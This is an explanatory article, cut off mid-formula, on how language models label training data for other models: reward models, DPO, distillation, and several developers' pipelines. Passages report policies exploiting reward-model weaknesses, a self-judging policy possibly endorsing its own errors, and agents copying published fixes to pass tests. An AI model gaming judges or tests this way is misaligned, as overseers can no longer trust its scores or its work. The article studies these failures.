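# Model-generated training labels: reward models that score synthetic data, and distillation from frontier models

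## How one model labels training data for another

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Developers build one in two broad phases. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In post-training, developers train it to answer questions and follow instructions, which requires narrower data: prompts, good answers to them, and some indication of which answers are better. People once supplied nearly all of this data, but other language models now supply much of it, partly because they cost less. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, estimates that one preference label costs about a dollar or more from a person, sometimes over ten dollars, and less than a cent from a frontier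 model.

A completion is the text a model writes in response to a prompt, called a rollout when the developer samples it during training. A labeller is any model whose output becomes a training target or training signal. The policy is the model being trained. When the policy learns to imitate another model, researchers call it the student and the other model the teacher.

A labeller can supply a whole completion, a score for a completion, a preference between two completions, or a probability for every possible next token. These labels differ in how much information they carry and how much access to the labeller they require.

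### Completions

In the simplest arrangement a stronger model writes an answer and the developer trains the student to reproduce it token by token. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For a prompt $x$ and completion $y$ the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. A token to which the student had given probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token at 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the largest corrections fall where the student would have written something else.

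The loss requires only text from the labeller, so a developer can use any model it can query, including a closed one behind a paid interface. Lambert describes this as common practice among makers of open models. However, a single completion shows the student only one way to answer. It doesn't show how good the alternatives were, or how to recover from a mistake that the labeller never made.

### Scores

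A score is a single number for a whole completion, and its standard source is a scalar reward model: a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the last token into that number. Developers train it on preference pairs, each consisting of two completions to one prompt with one marked as better. The bridge from pairs to scores is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score, the probability that completion $y_w$ beats completion $y_l$ is

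$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}}.$$

The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of this probability for the completion marked as better. Training lowers the loss by raising that completion's score relative to the other's.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any amount that depends on the prompt alone to both scores leaves every predicted preference unchanged. An answer that scores 1.1 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than an answer that scores 0.7 on another. This is one reason developers often recentre the scores to average zero for each prompt.

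Scores can also come from a judge, a language model that reads an instruction, a prompt and one or more completions and gives its verdict in words, with or without reasoning first. In MT-Bench, a benchmark for chat models, the judge is prompted to give a short explanation followed by A, B or a tie, and to disregard the order and length of the answers. Some developers add a rubric, a written list of criteria. Lambert reproduces one for a request that a museum curator suggest five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. Five of its ten items are hard rules, such as exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, and the other five are looser principles such as clarity and economy. Very often a model also writes the rubric. One template for science questions specifies 7 to 20 items, with weights of 1 to 5 for things a good answer should contain and negative weights for common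 pitfalls.

Some reward models for reasoning tasks give finer-grained scores. An outcome reward model estimates at every token the chance that the final answer will be correct. A process reward model labels each reasoning step as correct, neutral or incorrect.

Best-of-n selection takes less compute than other uses of a score. It samples $n$ completions and keeps the one with the highest score. When the kept completions become SFT data, practitioners call the procedure rejection sampling. Lambert reports that successful implementations draw 10 to 30 or more completions per prompt and commonly set the sampling temperature, which controls how much the output varies, between 0.7 and 1.0. The developer may keep the best completion for every prompt or the best few across the whole set. In Lambert's illustration with five prompts and four completions each, the five highest scores overall include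 two answers to one prompt and none to another. Ranking the whole set also requires comparing scores across prompts, and the Bradley-Terry loss does not determine how those scores compare.

Fine-tuning on sampled completions can change a model even if the labeller chose them poorly. Lambert therefore suggests experiments that compare each run on selected completions with a control run on randomly chosen ones. If training on the selected completions works no better than training on the random ones, the labeller's scores did not help.

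Reinforcement learning uses low scores as well as high ones. The policy writes completions, the labeller scores them, and each update makes high-scoring completions more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, measured by KL divergence (how far one probability distribution is from another, in units called nats). They do this because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Beyond that range, training on a flawed score can make the policy worse even as its score rises.

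### Preferences

A preference between two completions carries at most one bit of information, but Rafailov and colleagues note that relative judgements are often easier to collect from people than expert answers. When a labeller gives more detail, such as ratings of 5 and 2, developers usually record only which completion was "chosen" and which was "rejected", discarding the margin of 3. Meta's Llama 2 team kept such margins as a term in the Bradley-Terry loss. The Llama 3 team removed the term after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale.

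Preference pairs can train a scalar reward model, as above, or they can train the policy itself. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, applies the Bradley-Terry loss to an implicit score,

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

which measures how far the policy has raised a completion's probability above the level in a frozen reference model, usually the policy's own starting point; $\beta$ sets how strongly the method holds the policy to that reference. Each update makes the chosen completion likelier relative to the rejected one, with no separate reward model and no fresh sampling. The loss governs only the gap between the two, and Lambert observes that in practice both probabilities often fall, the rejected one further.

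Developers can make preference pairs without comparing the answers. For SmolLM 3 and Olmo 3, two open models from 2025, the developers took the chosen answers from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected answers from one with 0.6 billion, expecting the larger model to write better answers.

### Probabilities for every next token

A teacher can also supply a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position, instead of the single token that SFT supplies. The developer then needs access to those probabilities and, in most versions, a student that uses the same tokenizer as the teacher.

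Write $q$ for the teacher's distribution at some position and $p$ for the student's. The forward KL divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_v q(v) \log \frac{q(v)}{p(v)},$$

and the reverse KL divergence exchanges the two:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

Forward KL weights each token $v$ by the teacher's probability, so it penalises the student for giving low probability to tokens that the teacher is likely to produce. Reverse KL weights by the student's own probability, so it penalises the student for favouring tokens that the teacher is unlikely to produce. Both are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, but a smaller student usually cannot, so the choice between them affects what it learns. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) illustrates this with a teacher distribution that has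 two separate peaks and a student restricted to one. Forward KL spreads the student over both peaks and places probability in the gap between them, whereas reverse KL concentrates it near one peak and leaves the other uncovered.

The developer must also choose whose text to use when comparing the two models. In off-policy distillation, the teacher writes the text and the student learns to match the teacher's distribution at each token, normally under forward KL. SFT on a teacher's completions is the version of this that needs only text, since it uses the teacher's sampled token in place of its full distribution. The weakness is that the student continues its own text in use, not the teacher's. One odd token can lead to a context that the training data didn't cover, where another error is more likely. Lambert calls this mismatch exposure bias and uses a result from imitation learning to indicate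 its size. With an error rate of $\epsilon$ per step, the loss accumulated over $L$ steps can grow as $\epsilon L^2$, and an expert who corrects the learner along the learner's own path can reduce that to $\epsilon L$. He treats the result as an analogy for language models because its assumptions do not fully hold for them.

On-policy distillation applies that remedy. The student writes, the teacher reads what the student wrote, and the teacher's probabilities at each position are the training signal. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) presented one early form, along with a family of losses that runs from forward to reverse KL. The usual choice today is reverse KL, summed over the tokens of the student's rollouts. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, distinguish three ways of computing it. A developer can compare the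 whole vocabulary at every position, or only the $k$ tokens that the student rates most likely, or only the token that the student actually wrote. The last is the lightest and the most common. Its signal for a token $y_t$ is

$$\log q(y_t) - \log p(y_t),$$

positive where the teacher gives the token more probability than the student did, and negative where it gives less. A developer can feed this into the machinery of reinforcement learning as a reward for each token.

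### Four completions to one prompt

Suppose a policy writes four completions to a prompt, and a scalar reward model scores them 0.2, 1.1, 0.7 and −0.3. Best-of-four selection keeps the completion at 1.1 and adds it to the SFT set as if a teacher had written it. The set doesn't keep the score, so it has no record of how close the decision was. The chosen completion has only a 0.60 chance of beating the one at 0.7 under the Bradley-Terry formula, and a 0.43 chance of being the best of the four under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the formula to rankings of more than two items.

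To get a clearer contrast in a preference pair, the developer takes the best and worst completions. Their scores differ by 1.4, so the reward model estimates the probability that the first is preferable as $1/(1+e^{-1.4})$, or about 0.80. If that figure is right, about one in five such pairs ranks the worse completion first. The developer gives DPO the pair without this probability. At the first step, the policy is still identical to its frozen copy, so both implicit scores are zero, the implied preference is 0.5 and the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. Training then lowers the loss by widening the gap between the two implicit scores, and it does so just as strongly for a doubtful pair as for an obvious one.

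Reinforcement learning would use all four scores. Leaving aside the penalty for drift, an algorithm that compares each score with the group average of 0.425 would make the completions that scored 1.1 and 0.7 more likely and the other two less likely.

On-policy distillation gives the completion as a whole no score. Say that at some position the student wrote a token to which it had given probability 0.5, and that the teacher, reading the same text up to that point, gives the token 0.1. The signal is $\ln(0.1/0.5)$, about −1.61, and the update makes the token less likely in that place. (Li and colleagues write the same quantity as a loss, with the sign reversed.)

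The number scores the token the student wrote but does not show which token would have been better. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, with student probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and teacher probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The signal is −1.61, 0 or 1.10, depending on which token the student writes. Weighted by how often the student writes each token, these values average −0.585, which is the reverse KL divergence with its sign changed. Over many samples, the one-token signal therefore estimates the full comparison without bias, but any single sample can be a poor guide. Song and Zheng point out that when an update suppresses a token, the raw scores of the others rise in proportion to the student's existing probabilities. Suppressing the first token here would raise the second more than the third, although the teacher gives the third twice the probability of the second. Comparing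 the full vocabulary shows immediately that the teacher favours the third token, but it needs memory that grows with the size of the vocabulary.

### Where the methods came from

This use of the term distillation goes back to *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean. They trained a small network on the probabilities that a large one gave to every possible answer, which they called soft targets. They raised the temperature of both networks' outputs, which flattens the distributions and gives the smaller probabilities more influence on training. They also found that it helped to add a small loss term for the true labels, because a small network cannot match the large one exactly and does better to err towards the correct answer.

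Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush applied the idea to machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016). Matching a teacher's distribution over whole sentences would require summing over every sentence the teacher could produce, which is infeasible. Instead, they used the teacher to translate the training set with beam search, a procedure that keeps several promising partial translations at once, and trained the student on the results. *Explaining Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation as Data-Augmentation for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports that their method gained up to 4 points on English to German in BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. SFT on a chatbot's answers is much the same method, but uses sampled completions instead of beam search output.

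Learned scores come from a separate line of work, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained reward models on human comparisons for simulated control tasks and video games. Later teams applied the approach to summarization and then to instruction following. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model of 2022, annotators ranked four to nine completions per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Because pairs from the same prompt are similar, the team kept them in one training batch to stop the reward model from overfitting. The reward model, trained on these human rankings, then produced the scores used to train the policy.

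*Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, removed people from part of the earlier step as well. Its method trains an assistant to be harmless using a short written list of principles and no human labels for harm. The model first drafts an answer, then criticises it against one of the principles and rewrites it. It may repeat the criticism and rewriting several times, and the last version becomes SFT data. Next, a model reads a prompt, a principle and two answers labelled A and B. The answer whose letter gets the higher probability is marked as preferred. A reward model learns from these preference pairs, and reinforcement learning follows as in RLHF. Anthropic claimed to replace human feedback only in part, and still used human comparisons for helpfulness. Researchers came to call the wider approach reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

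During 2023 the practice spread to groups with small budgets. Stanford's Alpaca dataset contained 52,000 instructions with answers from an OpenAI model, about ten million tokens, for SFT. UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated answers from a range of models, was the first prominent preference dataset labeled by a model. Hugging Face combined the two approaches to train Zephyr, using SFT on model-written dialogues and then DPO on UltraFeedback pairs.

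### Labels with a verifier behind them, and labels without

The form of a label, whether a completion, score, preference or probability, does not show whether it is correct. It matters more whether anything other than a model's judgement supports the label. A verifier is a check that does not rely on a model's judgement, such as a unit test for a program, a proof checker or a known answer to an arithmetic problem.

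*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward model four completions, usually one right and three wrong, and tests whether it can pick out the right one. For instructions such as answering without the letter u, a short program checked which completions complied. No program could do this for factual accuracy, so the team had two language models label the completions separately, kept a label only where the models agreed, and inspected a sample by hand. Such agreement is much weaker evidence that a label is correct if the two models make the same mistakes. In mathematics, the team took a majority vote over answers and then checked every item manually, because automatic extraction of final answers had proved unreliable.

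The scalar reward model with the highest overall score on the benchmark picked the compliant completion in about 66 per cent of the instruction items, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. A reward model can evidently rate answers well in general and still miss a property that a few lines of code would identify correctly every time.

Verifiers can miss errors. A correct final answer can follow from faulty reasoning, and a unit test covers only the cases someone thought to write. Even if an outcome reward model is trained entirely on checked answers, its score for a new completion is still a judgement. The label is verified only if the check runs on the completion that enters training.

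Lambert's rule of thumb for preference data is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while synthetic labels have low noise and high bias. Collecting more labels helps with noise, because random errors tend to cancel, but it doesn't reduce bias. If a judge model favors long answers, adding more of its labels won't correct that, and the student model will learn the same preference.

In the example of the four completions, a known answer would show whether the one that scored 1.1 belonged in the SFT set. It would be of little help with the −1.61, which means that the teacher would seldom have written the token at that point. The token could still be right, and Song and Zheng warn that even a capable teacher can mislead once the student's text has gone off course.

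## What developers report about their pipelines

Companies that release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, often publish a technical report with each one. Most of what is publicly known about model-written labels at full scale comes from these reports. However, the developers are describing their own products, and they usually don't measure what each step of a successful pipeline contributed.

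The large pipelines of 2026 follow roughly the same order. The developer fine-tunes a base model on completions that other models wrote. It then trains specialist models, each for one kind of task such as coding or web search, by further fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Rewards come from verifiers where possible and from judges otherwise. Finally, the developer uses on-policy distillation to combine the specialists into a single student.

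### Completions from many teachers

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on its largest open model, lists a different set of teacher models for almost every kind of data. For chat, NVIDIA took opening prompts from public collections of conversations. GLM-5, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, wrote several answers to each prompt, and NVIDIA's judge model, Nemotron-GenRM, picked the best. A model also played the user in later turns, following hand-written strategies such as asking for clarification or challenging an assumption. In some conversations, NVIDIA left weaker answers in the earlier turns and trained the student only on the final answer, so that it would learn to answer well after a poor start.

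This is best-of-n selection, but NVIDIA does not give $n$ in its description of the step. It also does not compare the selected answers with randomly chosen ones, the control that Lambert recommends, so the judge's choices may have improved the chat data a great deal or hardly at all.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the teacher for competitive programming. It generated 1.2 million solutions in Python, 1.0 million in C++ and 1.3 million in Python with tool calls. DeepSeek-V3.2 generated 1.8 million mathematical solutions with tools, and a variant of it generated 1.9 million without. DeepSeek-V3.2 also generated about 370,000 conversations by working through tasks in a live computer terminal. MiniMax-M2.5 and a Qwen coding model fixed bugs in public software projects.

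The web search data came from three sources. MiniMax 2.1 answered questions that NVIDIA built by following chains of four to eight facts through Wikidata, a public database. GPT-OSS-120B had already written more than 97,000 research sessions for a public dataset, and NVIDIA kept the roughly 21,700 whose licences allowed commercial use. MiniMax 2.5 and GLM 5.1 were the teachers for questions that needed 50 to 100 searches.

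*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that for Super, the next model in the family, NVIDIA replaced DeepSeek-V4-Pro with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 as the teacher for mathematics and science. Ultra's reasoning scores had largely levelled off after one pass through DeepSeek-V4-Pro's data, whereas Super kept improving over several passes through Kimi K3's. NVIDIA hypothesizes that Kimi K3 reasons more concisely, so a smaller student needs to see each example more often. But Super is also much smaller than Ultra, with 120 billion parameters against 550 billion, so both the student and the teacher changed between the two cases.

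NVIDIA also used teachers before post-training. Super's base model trained on 1 trillion tokens with Ultra's base model as its teacher, and a smaller sibling called Lightning did the same with the previous Super as its teacher. The teachers supplied next-token probabilities for existing pre-training text, some of it synthetic, and neither teacher nor student generated new text. Lightning learned to match its teacher's probabilities for the 128 most likely tokens at each position, treating all other tokens as one extra token. Its loss gave a weight of 0.9 to matching these probabilities and 0.1 to predicting the token that actually followed. NVIDIA included the second term to give Lightning some signal on rare tokens.

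Developers also train on labels acquired or generated by others. Motif Technologies built the fine-tuning set for its 314-billion-parameter *Motif 3* (2026) primarily from selected Nemotron datasets. The model therefore learned from teachers that NVIDIA chose, and any systematic error in those teachers' answers could reach a model whose developer never queried them.

### What the filters check

Developers describe nearly all of this data as filtered, but the filters differ greatly in what they can detect. Those in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* span the range. The strictest applies to about 100,000 samples of CUDA code, which runs on NVIDIA's graphics chips. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B wrote several candidate programs for each generation task. NVIDIA compiled the candidates, checked their numerical output, timed the correct ones and kept the fastest. This works like best-of-n selection with a reward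 model, except that the score comes from running the code.

For the specialist in general reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote solutions to 95,164 mathematics problems. GPT-OSS-120B compared each solution with a reference answer, and NVIDIA kept the 545,431 solutions that GPT-OSS-120B accepted. A judge can misread a final answer, but comparing it with a reference requires far less judgment than picking the better of two essays.

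The contest programming data for the same specialist had a weaker filter. DeepSeek-V4 wrote ten solutions to each of about 18,000 problems, and NVIDIA removed those that failed to compile. A program can compile and still give the wrong output on every test. The proof data had a weaker check still: NVIDIA kept 82,737 samples that followed the requested format and finished within the length limit, and neither condition bears on whether a proof is valid. (NVIDIA did use real test cases later, when it trained a coding specialist by reinforcement learning on 3,500 of the harder problems. That added 2.4 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.)

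For software repair, NVIDIA rejected sessions that ended without a valid submission, fetched code from a remote repository, looped between editing and testing, left debugging statements behind, or never ran the tests. NVIDIA does not list passing the tests as a criterion. Motif was stricter with the data for its own software specialist, keeping only sessions whose changes passed the tests (*Motif 3*).

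Rewarding a model for passing tests can also reward copying, because the correct fix for a real project is often public. NVIDIA therefore blocked downloads from GitHub and deleted all later versions of the code from the training environment of its software specialist model, so that no recovery command could restore them. Motif discarded sessions in which the model had retrieved or reproduced the published fix.

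NVIDIA produced the translation data for Nemotron 3.5 with Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google. Gemma translated English documents into twelve Indian languages, scored its own translations from 0 to 100 and rewrote those below 75. It then scored the rewrites, and NVIDIA kept the ones that passed. People reviewed only a sample. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* acknowledges that a model may favour its own translations when judging them. Scores on five benchmarks in Indian languages rose by 5 to 10 points after the training stage that used this data, but the stage also included natural text in those languages, and NVIDIA did not separate the two contributions for Super.

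### Judges for tasks without a test

Tests can't check the quality of chat answers, office documents or essays, so developers train on a judge's scores and try to stop the policy from exploiting them. NVIDIA reports in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* that policies exploited weaknesses in the reward model more as they became larger and more capable, particularly when the reward model was smaller or weaker. Judges that reason before scoring reduced the problem, but substantial failures remained. NVIDIA does not report how often policies exploited the reward model with or without these judges.

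NVIDIA responded by building a stronger judge from Ultra's own fine-tuned checkpoint. The judge reads a conversation and two candidate answers, then returns a score for each answer and a ranking score. If NVIDIA also gives it a list of principles, it scores the answers on each principle before giving overall scores, and the policy trains on the overall scores. After each round of training, the team looked for weaknesses in the policy and collected data to address them. Because the judge follows written principles, the team could change what it rewarded without retraining it.

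For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA switched from having the judge compare the policy's answers with each other to having it compare each answer with a fixed one from Gemma 4. The reward became the average of the individual rubric item scores.

DeepSeek went further and used the policy as the judge. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which covers models of 1.6 trillion and 284 billion parameters, the company says it no longer uses scalar reward models in post-training. It still uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, it wrote prompts with rubrics and had the policy judge completions against those rubrics. It used reinforcement learning to train the model both to write answers and to judge them.

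DeepSeek gives two reasons for using the policy as its own judge. A model that can reason about a task should be able to apply the same reasoning to an answer, and this kind of judge needs only a small number of human annotations. The company describes the scores as "highly robust" but publishes no agreement rates, no comparison with a separate judge and no test of whether the policy learned to exploit itself. The lack of an exploitation test matters because the policy and the judge share parameters. If the model learns something false, it may write the falsehood and also mark it as correct. A separate judge might make the same mistake, but it would not have learned it from the same update.

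Moonshot AI described an earlier version of this arrangement in its technical report *Kimi K2* (2025). Kimi K2 acts as a judge, comparing pairs of its own answers against a set of rubrics. Some cover general qualities such as clarity, others forbid tricks such as opening with praise for the user's question, and human annotators wrote others for specific tasks. Moonshot keeps updating the judge on tasks with verifiable answers because it expects this to improve the judge's assessments of subjective tasks too. Moonshot acknowledges that the rubrics may favour answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous.

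Motif specifies in detail how it uses a judge to set rewards in *Motif 3*. For office documents, the judge compares the policy's document with a reference in both orders, because judges tend to favour one position. The policy earns 1 if it wins more comparisons than the reference, 0 if it wins fewer, and 0.5 if they tie. For difficult factual questions, the judge awards 1 for a correct answer, 0.666 for a partial one, 0.333 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong one. Leaving partial answers aside, a policy that maximises this reward should answer only when it has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. Unfinished answers earn 0 without going to the judge, so the policy can't collect the reward for declining by failing to finish.

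Motif rewards a Korean chat answer only if it has none of the eight faults on a rubric. The reward is then 0.5 for answers under 256 tokens, 1.5 for those between 512 and 1,023, and 1.0 for those in the bands on either side of that range. Motif chose this length preference and published it, unlike the unintended preferences that many judges have.

### Combining the specialists

Reinforcement learning on every task in a single mixed stage is hard to balance. NVIDIA reports in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* that as the number of environments grew, each domain supplied only a few samples per batch, which diluted its signal. NVIDIA kept the mixed stage but also trained more than ten specialists in parallel, some from the model that stage produced and others from earlier checkpoints. In *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek replaced the mixed stage with on-policy distillation from more than ten specialists to merge their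 skills. In both pipelines, the specialist for a prompt's domain acts as the teacher.

The two companies disagree about how much of the teacher's distribution to use. DeepSeek compares the whole vocabulary at every position. It argues that the usual shortcut of using only the token the student wrote gives noisy updates and often makes training unstable. This noise is the sampling error described in the earlier three-token example.

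Full comparison requires a lot of memory. With a vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens and 16 bits per number, the teacher's probabilities for a single rollout of 100,000 tokens would take up about 26 gigabytes. DeepSeek instead saves the teacher's final internal state at each position, which is a much shorter list of numbers, and recomputes the probabilities from it when the student trains. It also sorts the training samples by teacher, so that only one teacher's output layer, which turns the saved states into probabilities, has to be in memory at a time.

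In experiments it calls preliminary, NVIDIA found that matching the full vocabulary, or only the few most likely tokens, did consistently worse than the one-token shortcut on some tasks that involve many steps with tools. NVIDIA explains that when the student's text looks unfamiliar to the teacher, the teacher's full distribution is very noisy, and matching all of it does more harm than matching one token. Motif's software could also match the full vocabulary, but the company used the shortcut and gives no reason. Neither NVIDIA nor DeepSeek publishes figures for its comparison, so outsiders cannot tell whether their results disagree because of the teachers, the tasks or the implementation.

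NVIDIA publishes the student's scores before and after distillation, along with the specialists' scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the student rose from 65.8 to 71.7, close to its teacher's 72.5. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work in a computer terminal, it reached 54.0, above its teacher's 50.0. NVIDIA suggests this is because the student picked up useful habits from the office-work specialist. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, the student gained only 1.1 of the 6.5 points that separated it from its teacher. That teacher, the reasoning specialist, had learned from a large set of DeepSeek-V4-Pro solutions that the student had never seen. On-policy distillation scores only what the student writes, and NVIDIA believes the student seldom wrote the kinds of reasoning that would have helped.

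NVIDIA found that distillation worked poorly when the teacher and student had trained on different completions, so it first fine-tuned the student briefly on data like the teacher's. One of the few ablations in the report tests this step. On GDPval, a benchmark of professional work assignments, the student's score rose from 28.9 to 35.3 with distillation alone and to 46.7 when fine-tuning came first, while the teacher scored 49.5. On BrowseComp, which tests difficult web searches, the student's score rose from 31.0 to 33.0 with distillation alone and to 44.4 with both steps. Most of the improvement on these two benchmarks therefore depended on ordinary fine-tuning. NVIDIA does not report the student's score immediately after that fine-tuning, so some of the gain may have come from the fine-tuning alone.

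In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA reports that some benchmarks peaked within a few steps of distillation and then declined as training continued. It does not name these benchmarks in its description of distillation or say how far they fell. To address the declines, NVIDIA split distillation into two stages. The first lasted 30 steps and gave most weight to skills that improved early and tended to decline later, such as coding with tools. The second lasted 40 steps and focused on chat and vision, which had improved more slowly.

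During the second stage, NVIDIA replaced the coding and reasoning teachers with a frozen copy of the student, which discouraged the student from drifting on those tasks. It also softened the remaining teachers, mixing 20 per cent of the teacher's distribution with 80 per cent of the student's own. For the earlier token, to which the student gave probability 0.5 and the teacher 0.1, the softened target is 0.42, so the signal shrinks from −1.61 to −0.17. Even if the teacher gave the token zero probability, the signal could not fall below $\ln 0.8$, or about −0.22, which limits the damage from one badly mistaken teacher prediction.

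This kind of distillation does not check whether the student's answers are correct. *Motif 3* states that the verifiers are switched off during distillation. If the student writes a program that fails its tests, but the teacher assigns every token a high probability, training does not correct the error.

### Olmo 3, a fully open pipeline

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released Olmo 3 in 2025 with its training data, code, and intermediate and final parameters. The lab post-trained the model with supervised fine-tuning on model-written completions, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The DPO pairs include those from the large and small Qwen 3 models described earlier. During reinforcement learning, programs check answers to mathematics, coding and precise instruction-following tasks, and a judge scores open-ended chat.

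The release lets researchers answer questions that the other reports leave open. They can read the individual pairs, measure the model before and after each stage, or repeat a stage with the labels shuffled. However, Alibaba published the parameters but not the training data of the Qwen 3 models that produced the labels, so nobody outside the company can trace where a bias in those labels came from.

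### What closed laboratories have published

OpenAI and Anthropic do not describe their pipelines in comparable detail, but both have explained how a written policy can direct a labeller. *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), by Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a method for teaching safety rules to models that reason before they answer. A model reads a request together with the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. A judge that also has the policy text scores the result, and OpenAI discards low-scoring completions. It then removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining completions, so that the model learns to recall the rules without seeing them in the prompt.

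In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the same kind of judge supplies the reward but is given only the answer, not the reasoning. OpenAI hid the reasoning because rewarding it directly might teach the model to write reasoning that looks good but does not reflect how it reached its answer. The method needs no human-written completions, but people wrote the policy, and the training data depends on how well the judge applies it.

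Anthropic's equivalent is a document it calls a constitution, which describes the values and behaviour it wants from its model, Claude. Anthropic has also described an earlier version, a set of principles for Constitutional AI. It published a new, much more detailed constitution on 21 January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). A spokesperson told Fortune that models need to understand why Anthropic wants certain behaviour if they are to exercise judgement in new situations.

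Claude now has a larger role in making the data. According to Anthropic, Claude uses the constitution to produce material that helps it learn the document, conversations where the document might apply, answers in line with the document's values, and rankings of possible answers. Anthropic says all of these can be used to train future versions of Claude, which leaves open how much of each it uses. Because one generation of Claude interprets the constitution for the next, a consistent misreading could affect both the examples and the rankings.

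The table lists the main labellers in these pipelines and whatever check each developer describes beyond the labeller's own judgement.

| Developer and model | Labeller | What it labels | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 Ultra | GLM-5 as writer, Nemotron-GenRM as judge | Chat answers | None described |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 Ultra | DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B | CUDA programs | Compilation, numerical tests and timing |
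| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 Ultra | DeepSeek-V4-Pro as writer, GPT-OSS-120B as judge | Mathematical solutions for the reasoning specialist | Reference answers, which the judge applies |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3.5 Super | Gemma-4-31B as translator and judge | Translations into twelve Indian languages | Human review of a sample |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | The policy itself, with rubrics | Answers to tasks that are hard to verify | A small number of human annotations |
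| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten specialists | Every token the student writes | None described during distillation |
| Motif Technologies, Motif 3 | An unnamed judge | Office documents | None; the judge compares with a reference in both orders |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K2 | The policy itself, with rubrics | Answers to subjective requests | Practice for the judge on verifiable tasks |
| Allen Institute for AI, Olmo 3 | Qwen 3 models of two sizes | Preference pairs | None on each pair, but the data is public |
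| OpenAI, deliberative alignment | A judge with the safety policy | Reasoning and answers to safety prompts | None described for each completion |
| Anthropic, Claude | Claude, with the constitution | Answers and rankings | None described |

### Unnamed teachers and self-run evaluations

Even the detailed reports do not identify every labeller. NVIDIA trained its office-work specialist on sessions generated by a model that *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes only as "a strong model". The omission matters for one of the report's largest gains, a rise from 28.9 to 46.7 on GDPval, because the preparatory fine-tuning used the same kind of data. DeepSeek says that it first fine-tuned its specialists on high-quality data for each domain, but does not say in its account of that stage who or what wrote the data. The source of such data is commercially sensitive because some closed laboratories have accused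 competitors of training on their models' outputs without permission.

The evaluations also rely on models. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic score the work assignments in GDPval, and another OpenAI model grades Humanity's Last Exam. Using outside judges is better than letting a model grade itself, but the judges and the teachers may still share preferences, in which case a student could score well by imitating those preferences.

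Results can also differ sharply with the measure. Nemotron 3.5 Super scored 52.7 on NVIDIA's internal chat benchmark, against 34.3 for the much larger Ultra. On IFBench, where programs can check whether an answer follows its instructions, Super scored 70.9 and Ultra 82.9. The models differ in too many ways to attribute Super's lower IFBench score to the judge. But NVIDIA tracked the training of Super's alignment specialist with an internal chat benchmark, so its process was best placed to find improvements in chat.

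*Motif 3* reports benchmark scores for the base model and the finished model but not for the fine-tuned student before distillation, so readers cannot tell how much distillation added. It also plots each specialist's average reward, which rises during reinforcement learning. This is reasonable evidence of progress on the training tasks for specialists whose rewards are based on tests, but rewards that depend on a judge would also rise if the policy were learning to exploit the judge's mistakes.

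## What the mathematics predicts

Simple probability models predict how much of a rise in a judge's scores comes from better answers and how much from exploiting the judge's errors. The split depends mostly on how large those errors can get and whether they vary with what the policy writes.

### Selection by a noisy score

Suppose a completion's true quality $X$ and the labeller's error $Z$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The labeller returns the score $S = X + Z$. The developer uses best-of-$n$ selection.

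Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, put the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws at roughly

$$(0.2069 \ln \ln n + 0.942)^4,$$

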